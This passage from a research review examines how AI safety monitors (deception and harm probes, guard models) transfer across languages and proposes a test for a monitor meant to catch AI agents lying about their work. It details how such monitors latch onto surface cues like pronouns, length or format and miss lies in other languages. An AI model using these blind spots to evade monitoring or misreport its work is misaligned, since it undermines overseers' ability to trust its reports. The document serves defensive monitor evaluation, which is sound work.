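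In a related test, probes transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but Nyoma acknowledges the shared template as a problem. Scores were lower when the format changed, with an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family for probes trained on role-play and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse. The probes therefore seem to detect the format in part. The rest of the signal could come from deception or from any instruction to say something false.

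Another experiment fits the idea that the probe detects fiction. Nyoma calculated the average difference between activations for lies and honest answers, then added it to the activations for honest questions. The model gave no plausible false answers to the eight questions and instead produced incoherent, story-like text, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. This is only weak support, because large changes to activations often produce nonsense.

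Translated template lies are an easy test because the honest and deceptive prompts still differ in the same way after translation. A perfect score also can't show whether the probe works better in some languages than in others. In ordinary use, a deceptive answer may follow the same simple question as an honest one, with no instruction to lie. Role-play prompts in which the character tells the truth would separate role-play from deception, just as adding rivals separated the two properties in Jayabahu's game.

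### Harmful requests that mix languages

Li and colleagues' results seem opposite to Nyoma's. Li and colleagues audited probes on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One test used code-switched requests, which mix English with another language. A harm probe trained in English performed no better than guessing. They then trained a new probe on ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples from each, and compared it with the English probe on the same activations and labels. They also repeated the comparison with a larger training set.

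| Model | AUROC, English training | AUROC, ten languages | Change | Change in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.488 | 0.483 | −0.005 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.546 | 0.518 | −0.028 | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.461 | 0.494 | +0.033 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.516 | 0.491 | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| Mean | 0.503 | 0.497 | −0.006 | −0.005 |

For three of the four models, the direction of the change reversed when the experiment was repeated, so the differences between models are probably noise. The results for individual languages are even less certain because each comes from only 100 requests. If the two labels were evenly split, a probe that guessed at random would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 percent of tests. All but three of the 80 scores for individual languages fall in that range. A check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also found almost no change, from 0.489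 to 0.494.

The harm probes trained in English also scored near chance on the requests labeled English, from 0.474 to 0.576 for the original probe, so their scores in other languages don't show that such probes fail to transfer. Some of Rahbar's agreement probes had the same problem.

One possible reason is that the probe and the labels measured different things. A model can recognize a harmful request and refuse it, so a harmful request can get a harmless response. Li and colleagues give the example of a request for a graphic description of domestic violence, which Llama refused. Their probe for harmful requests gave it a score of 0.998, while their probe for unsafe responses gave it 0.069. In the code-switching test, the labels came from another model, Llama-Guard. If Llama-Guard was judging the responses, a probe for harmful requests could score poorly even if it identified every harmful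 request correctly.

Baselines that had access to the response beat the probes on code-switched requests, by an average of 0.217 AUROC in the main version of the test. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because mixing languages may also have disrupted the representation of harm, and training on ten languages one at a time may not prepare a probe for sentences that combine two of them.

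| | Nyoma | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | lying | harm |
| Test prompts | questions about capital cities, in one language at a time | varied requests that mix English with another language |
| Labels | set by the instruction to the model | judgments by Llama-Guard |
| Main control | prompt length | same activations and labels for both probes |
| Score of the English-trained probe | 1.000 | 0.503 |
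| Main doubt | the instruction reveals the label | the labels may not match what the probe learned |

The two studies therefore don't conflict, and neither measures how well an English harm monitor would work on ordinary Swahili. A test of that would need requests written entirely in Swahili, labels for the same property in both languages, and a monitor that performs well on matching English requests.

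Other parts of the audit show how easily a surface cue can affect a monitor's score. In one test, the numbers attached to the requests were correlated with the labels. In another, response length alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. A programming error also once replaced some of the training text with placeholders, and a probe scored perfectly by detecting them, so a perfect score is a good reason to check for surface cues.

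### Harm features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to look for harm features that languages share. They prompted the models with English questions about potentially harmful uses of technology and with translations of these questions into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Other language models judged whether each response was harmful. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the five features at the end of the prompt that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

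The features were usually most informative in late layers. In Qwen, languages also shared the most features there. The harm lists for Arabic and Russian had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.515, equivalent to sharing three or four of the five features. In Llama and Gemma, sharing peaked in the middle layers instead. A monitor on the layer that works best in English may therefore not be on the layer where languages share the most features.

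English shared the fewest features with other languages. In the late layers, its similarity to any other language never exceeded 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma or 0.125 in Qwen. Even 0.125 corresponds to only about one shared feature. This is discouraging for monitors trained in English, but the low overlap may have other causes. The questions were written in English and translated into the other seven languages. If the models gave few harmful answers in English, the English feature lists would also be less reliable, which would lower their overlap with every other list. Comparing two halves of the English data would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

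Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared the directions of harm features with those of features that identify the language. The average cosine similarity in late layers was about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but around 0.1 in Gemma. A monitor that uses a harm direction similar to a language direction might give all text in that language higher scores, harmful or not, so the same threshold would not suit every language.

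It's unclear whether harm features or harmless features depend more on language. The results describe harmless features as more widely shared across languages in Llama's late layers, but the discussion describes harmless features as more dependent on language in both Llama and Qwen. Lists of five features, like the earlier lists of the most informative neurons, are also too short to show how much of the whole representation is shared across languages.

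The layers that affect safety also vary by language. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, scaled each layer's contribution up and down and measured how the number of safe responses changed in 18 languages. Layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B affected safety in many of these languages. Layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. This is another reason not to choose a monitor's layer from English data alone, although the experiment measured each layer's effect on responses, not how well a probe can detect harm there.

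### Literal and localized requests in four African languages

Translations may miss how people express a harmful request. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) therefore used two versions of harmful English prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal machine translation to make the first version, then rewrote it to fit local culture and ways of speaking, keeping the harmful intent, to make the second.

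The researchers calculated a direction in English by subtracting the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones. They did the same in each African language. If *r*<sub>en</sub> is the English difference and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> the difference in language ℓ, the share of the English signal that remains is

retained component = 100 × (*r*<sub>en</sub>·*r*<sub>ℓ</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub>·*r*<sub>en</sub>).

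For example, if unsafe English prompts are on average 10 units further along the English direction than safe ones, and unsafe Twi prompts are on average 0.6 units further than safe Twi prompts, the retained component is 6 percent. A negative value means that unsafe prompts are on average less far along the direction than safe ones. The table gives results at layer 16, first for literal prompts and then for localized ones.

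| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Swahili in Llama was the only combination that retained at least 10 percent. The link with English was already weak in the literal translations, and localizing the prompts made little difference, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the weakness.

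Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to their safety mechanisms. Their evidence is that the cosine similarity between the literal and localized directions was 0.95 to 0.996. High similarity is expected even if a model doesn't recognize the harm, because the two versions make the same request and the researchers subtracted the same average for safe prompts from both. If the safe prompts differ from the harmful ones in topic or style, both directions will include that difference.

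The English direction also doesn't separate harm from refusal. Oppong and colleagues call it a refusal direction, but if a model refuses harmful English requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal have the same labels. A low retained component in Hausa could mean that the model doesn't represent the harm, or that it represents the harm but not refusal. In the second case, a monitor could still detect the harm.

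The measure doesn't directly predict how well a monitor would work, either. In Mistral, an English probe classified unsafe Swahili prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence, even though the retained component was negative. Tokenization could also explain some of the weak results, especially in Amharic, whose words break into many tokens. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that their evidence is only correlational.

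Ivanova (2026) tested one model in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and found that refusal representations transferred well from languages where the model already refused harmful requests fairly reliably, but poorly from languages where it rarely refused them.

A monitor that predicts unsafe responses has to cope with models responding differently to the same prompt in different languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. This figure may overstate the inconsistency, because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each language independently had an 84 percent chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree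 about 12 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement also comes from GPT-4o, whose labels only partly matched those of human annotators (κ = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Text moderation in eleven languages

Moderation systems that read text instead of activations can also confuse harm with its usual wording. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested this on hate speech in 11 languages, using two kinds of cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases express hate without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless cases resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they mention a minority group, quote a hateful statement to criticize it or use profanity for emphasis. A system that relies on alarming words should therefore do badly on both.

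The five systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. The table shows how well four of the systems distinguished harmful cases from harmless ones in six of the languages. The scores for the keyword list and for native speakers are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on harmful and harmless cases. The other scores are AUROCs, which measure how well a system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

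| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

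The systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labeled 55 percent of the harmless cases hateful. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify harm largely by its form.

This is convincing for the keyword list and the toxicity classifier, which perform close to chance even in English. For the larger guard models, an AUROC above 0.8 on such difficult cases suggests that they use more than alarming words in the best-served languages. They may also have scored lower because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The harmful and harmless cases are not matched pairs, so they may differ in topic as well as in what the text does. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds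 moderation systems.

Larger models helped much more in some languages than in others. In nine of the 11 languages, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest guard model to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, it barely changed. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so training on a language doesn't guarantee that a system will work well in it.

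The keyword list failed differently across languages, depending on how many words it covered in each. In English, it flagged 52.7 percent of the harmless cases and missed 60.7 percent of the harmful ones. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3 percent of the harmless cases but missed every harmful one. Someone who looked only at false alarms might think the system treated Arabic speakers especially well. The list matched nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari and the test cases were in Latin letters.

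Some harm can't be detected from the words of a single message in any language. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats," which could come from an unknown adult grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. They argue that behaviors such as asking for secrecy should be easier to recognize across languages than particular words, but they did not test this because suitable test sets don't exist.

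### Grammar is rarely the variable

These studies vary language, resources, culture and script, often several at once. None chose languages that differ in one grammatical feature while keeping other differences small. Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose languages from different families with different scripts, and Oppong and colleagues chose languages with little training data. The literal and localized prompts keep the language constant but change the wording and cultural setting. All the Hindi cases in the moderation tests are in Latin letters, so the effect of script also remains unclear.

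There are two partial exceptions. First, Sabadin and colleagues' harmless cases include negated statements of hate, and languages express negation differently. Turkish, for example, puts it in the middle of the verb. But the scores above combine negation with other kinds of harmless text, and nobody selected the languages for how they express negation. Second, the same layers of Llama mattered for safety in Japanese and Korean, which have similar grammar and different scripts. The two languages also share many words borrowed from Chinese, so grammar is only one possible explanation.

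A harm monitor has to use grammar when the same words can describe different acts. "My neighbor threatened me" may come from someone who needs help, while "I threatened my neighbor" describes something the user did. In Turkish, these are *Komşum beni tehdit etti* and *Komşumu tehdit ettim*. Both begin with the neighbor, and the word endings show who made the threat. A monitor that reacts only to the words for "neighbor" and "threaten" would treat the two sentences alike in either language. One that had learned from English that whoever is mentioned first made the threat would wrongly blame the neighbor in the second Turkish sentence.

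## Designing a cross-language test for a safety monitor

The methods used in the grammatical experiments can also test whether a monitor detects deception or a surface cue that accompanied it in English. This section proposes a test based on those methods, and nobody appears to have published one like it.

Suppose a company uses a monitor to catch AI agents that lie about their own work. In the monitor's English training data, most of the lies are claims such as "I read the letter" when the agent never opened it. Most of the honest answers are statements about the world, such as "The letter is from a bank." The monitor could then do well by detecting the word "I."

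### A pronoun that many languages leave out

Studies of human liars disagree about first-person pronouns. *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* says many studies find that people use fewer of them when they lie, while *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* cites evidence that deceitful messages contain more. A monitor's training data could show either pattern, so the developer should first add and remove "I" in English sentences to see which way the monitor's score moves. A probe can probably detect grammatical person. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), first- and third-person prompts gave nearly unrelated directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine similarity of −0.04 in one comparison.

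English requires a subject pronoun. Italian speakers usually leave it out, but the verb shows the person, as in *ho letto* ("I have read") and *ha letto* ("he or she has read"). *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, which examines whether pronouns can help detect human lies in such languages, puts the rate of overt subject pronouns in Italian and Spanish at only 20 to 30 percent. Japanese speakers also leave the pronoun out, and their verbs do not show the person. Dryer's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects* gives the example *tegami o yon-da* ("letter OBJECT read-PAST"), which can mean that I, we, he, she or they read the letter.

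The table shows when four hypothetical monitors would raise a flag. One detects the pronoun, another detects first-person marking on any word, a third detects the agent talking about itself, and the last detects deception. In every row, the context makes clear that the agent means itself.

| Statement | Pronoun | Marked person | Self-reference | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the letter," a lie | flag | flag | flag | flag |
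| *Ho letto la lettera*, a lie | no flag | flag | flag | flag |
| *Tegami o yonda*, a lie | no flag | no flag | flag | flag |
| "I read the letter," the truth | flag | flag | flag | no flag |

Testing a monitor in another language reveals whether it depends on a pronoun or a verb ending, but not whether it merely detects self-reference, because agents can talk about themselves in any language. Checking for that requires honest statements by the agent about its own work, which a monitor that only detects self-reference would wrongly flag.

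A real monitor probably responds to a mix of these signals, so the developer should measure how much each one changes the score. Italian allows the pronoun *io* "I" for emphasis, as in *Io ho letto la lettera*. If adding *io* raises the score more than adding a neutral word such as *ieri* "yesterday," the monitor is reacting to the pronoun. If Italian lies still score low with *io*, the missing pronoun isn't the main reason the monitor misses them.

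### Choosing the languages

Dryer's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of grammatical features, covers 711 languages. Of these, 82 normally require a subject pronoun, 437 express it with an affix on the verb, and 61 have only pronouns that speakers often leave out. The rest use other systems or a mixture. Grambank's *Feature GB522* records whether speakers can omit a subject that is clear from context, which they can in 1,135 languages and cannot in 400. Grambank's *Feature GB089* records whether a suffix on the verb can mark an intransitive subject, and Witzlack-Makarevich's *Can the S argument be indexed by a prefix/proclitic on the verb* does the same for prefixes. Combining these three features gives a first list of languages that drop the subject pronoun, divided into those that mark the subject on the verb and those that don't.

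The developer still has to check each language. If a language allows the pronoun to be omitted but rarely omits it, Dryer counts the pronoun as required, while Grambank counts the language as allowing omission. Dryer classifies Finnish as mixed because it normally requires third-person pronouns but omits first- and second-person ones, so Finnish belongs with Italian in a test of "I." WALS and Grambank also have gaps. Skirgård (2023) puts missing data in WALS at 84 percent, and Boguraev and colleagues note that Grambank has no entries for German, Spanish, Bulgarian or Romanian. Even expert descriptions can conflict. Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, cite two accounts of Wichí, a South American language, one listing 22 consonants and the other 16.

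Testing only English, Italian and Japanese would not be enough, because they differ in much more than pronouns. Dryer finds that languages that require pronouns are most common in northern Europe and West Africa, while languages that drop the pronoun without marking person are mostly in East and Southeast Asia and Australia. As in the proposed test of the dual, the developer needs to compare related languages that differ in this feature, but here the comparisons should cover several families.

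| Family | Requires the pronoun | Drops it, person on the verb | Drops it, no person on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | English, French | Italian, Spanish | |
| Dravidian | | Tamil | Malayalam |
| Sino-Tibetan | | Hakha Lai | Mandarin |
| Other | a West African language | Turkish | Japanese |

Tamil *paṭittēn* means "I read," while Malayalam *vāyiccu* means "read" with any subject. A monitor that relies on the pronoun should give lower scores to lies in Italian than in French, and one that relies on person endings on the verb should give lower scores to lies in Malayalam than in Tamil. *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* supports comparing pairs of sister languages. Some of the pairs may be impractical, since few models are likely to know much Hakha Lai, a language of Myanmar.

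Choosing one language from each family would not guarantee grammatical variety. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reports that for 32 percent of the languages in Grambank, the grammatically closest language belongs to another family. It recommends choosing languages by their features, from those with suitable data. The developer can also use lang2vec to check that the languages without pronouns are not simply the ones least like English overall.

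Russian and Polish allow a comparison within each language:

| Language | "I am reading the letter" | "I was reading the letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | *czytam list* | *czytałem list* |
| Russian | *čitaju pis'mo* | *čital pis'mo* |

The four test sentences, one in the present and one in the past for both Polish and Russian, all leave out the subject pronoun. Polish verbs mark the first person in both tenses, but Russian verbs mark it only in the present, so the past form *čital* ("read") could have any masculine singular subject. If the monitor's score falls more from present to past in Russian than in Polish, the missing person marking is a likely cause. Differences in script and training text can't easily explain this, because they affect both tenses. The Russian past sentence needs a context in which leaving out the pronoun sounds natural. *Partial pro-drop*, a discussion on a linguists'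 mailing list, describes a corpus study in which Russian and its closest relatives used more pronouns in the past than in the present, while most other Slavic languages showed no difference.

### Writing the items and freezing the monitor

The items must not reveal the answer through a single part of the conversation. Suppose the agent's log shows whether it opened the letter, and the agent then says whether it read it. Two of the four combinations are lies, so neither the log nor the statement alone is enough to identify them.

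A false sentence that a researcher inserts may not reflect any intention to deceive, so the developer should also include lies that the model produced itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how to match lies with true answers. In one pair of conversations, a model followed a hint from an answer key without mentioning it. The hint was right in the first conversation and wrong in the second. The researchers then added a follow-up question and the answer "Yes," which was true in the first conversation and a lie in the second. One of their scores takes the score for the conversation with "Yes" and subtracts the score for the same conversation with "No." This would cancel any effect of language that changes both scores equally.

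Native speakers should write the items from a description of the situation rather than translate them from English. A translator who starts from "I read the letter" may keep the pronoun in Italian or Japanese, where a speaker would normally drop it, and so remove the difference the test depends on. Awkward translation could also make every statement look unusual to the monitor, or make a lie harder to tell from a mistake. Other speakers should judge whether each item sounds natural, who its subject is and whether it is deceptive. Running the test on translations as well would show how much translation changes the scores.

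The honest items should include some that look deceptive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that deception probes often flagged honest responses involving sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The type of lie should also stay the same across languages. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that matching a probe to the type of deception could raise AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. If the English lies were about the agent's work and the Tamil ones were flattery, a lower score in Tamil could come from the different type of lie rather than the language.

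The developer fixes the monitor's weights, layer, token position and threshold before seeing any results in other languages. If the frozen monitor fails in Italian, the developer can train a new one on Italian to test whether the signal is still decodable.

Within each language, lies and honest statements should have the same average length in tokens and use the same script. Where people write a language in two scripts, as with Serbian, the developer can run the items in both. Tokenizers will still split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, so the analysis should include tokens per word. The model also has to understand the items, which the developer can check by asking it, in the same language, who read the letter and whether the statement matches the log. Boguraev and colleagues trained their interventions only on items that the model handled correctly. For a monitor,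 the developer should report results both with and without the items the model misunderstood, because users will also write sentences that the model misunderstands.

### Why ten related languages are not ten observations

Suppose the monitor misses more lies in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Romanian than in English. All six usually drop subject pronouns, but they inherited this from Latin along with much of their vocabulary, so the six results could have a single cause unrelated to pronouns. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who observed that cultures resemble one another partly through common descent and borrowing.

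A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If the results of *n* related languages have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent languages when estimating an average. With six languages and a correlation of 0.8, this is 6/5, or 1.2.

Treating languages as independent can greatly affect a study's conclusions. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed rules about which grammatical features occur together. They found support for 174 when they treated languages as independent, but only 89 after they accounted for ancestry and geography. Geography matters because neighboring languages borrow from one another, as Japanese has from Chinese. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), in *Statistical bias control in typology*, found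 these regional effects as important as ancestry. They also argue that a large, varied sample with statistical controls can replace one restricted to independent languages.

For the monitor, the controls could take the form of a regression on the score of each item:

score = baseline + β<sub>1</sub> × lie + β<sub>2</sub> × pronoun + β<sub>3</sub> × person on verb + adjustments for language, family, region and item + error.

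Lie, pronoun and person on verb are each 1 if present and 0 if not. A good deception monitor should have a large β<sub>1</sub>, with β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> near zero. The adjustments let each language and family have its own average score, so a low average throughout Romance does not count as six separate pieces of evidence about pronouns. The effects themselves may also differ between families, as Jaeger, Graff and colleagues (2011) explain in *Mixed effect models for genetic and areal dependencies in linguistic typology*, and the regression can allow for this by giving each family its own β. This takes a lot of data. In their 504-language sample, 69 of the 109 families had only one language, which left too little data to settle whether the effect held across families.

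The test avoids part of this problem by adding and removing the pronoun within each language. If *io* changes the monitor's scores in Italian, common ancestry can't be the reason, because both versions are Italian. More language families are then needed only to show that the effect is general. Person marking is harder to test this way because it is fixed in most languages, so β<sub>3</sub> depends mainly on comparisons between languages and on cases like Russian.

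### The same ranking with a worse monitor

A monitor may rank lies above honest statements equally well in two languages and still work badly in one of them. Suppose that in English, scores for honest statements average 0 and scores for lies average 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1 percent false alarms and detects 95 percent of lies. If the word "I" adds 1 point to every statement about the agent's work, true or false, then dropping it in Italian lowers both averages by 1, and the same threshold detects only about 75 percent of lies.

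With these distributions, AUROC depends only on the gap between the averages. It is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below 4/√2, which is 0.998 in both languages. The detection rate also depends on the threshold. In Italian, the average harmful score is 3, only 0.67 above the threshold, so the monitor detects 75 percent of harmful cases. The table also includes two other possible changes.

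| Scores compared with English | AUROC | False alarms (%) | Detection (%) | Detection with the threshold reset to 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.998 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| Both averages 1 lower | 0.998 | 0.04 | 75 | 95 |
| Both averages 1 higher | 0.998 | 9 | 99.6 | 95 |
| Only the harmful average 1 lower | 0.983 | 1 | 75 | 75 |

The second and fourth rows have the same detection rate but need different fixes. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 fixes the second if the system can recognize the language, which is difficult when users mix languages. In the fourth, the monitor has lost part of its signal, so a lower threshold can restore detection only by causing more false alarms.

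For each language, a developer should report AUROC and the false-alarm and detection rates at the threshold used in deployment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports AUROC and the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms for its deception probes. The developer should also report the detection rate after resetting the threshold on separate benign items in that language, and the average benign and harmful scores, which show whether scores have shifted overall. Error rates should be reported separately for honest statements that contain the suspected cue and for lies that lack it.

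These rates need confidence intervals, because measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many items. Ten false alarms in 1,000 benign items give a rate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. With no false alarms in 100 items, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. The report for each language should also state the model's accuracy on the comprehension questions, the script, and whether native speakers wrote the items. An average across languages can't replace these figures. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found that a skewed choice of languages can make multilingual performance look better than it is.
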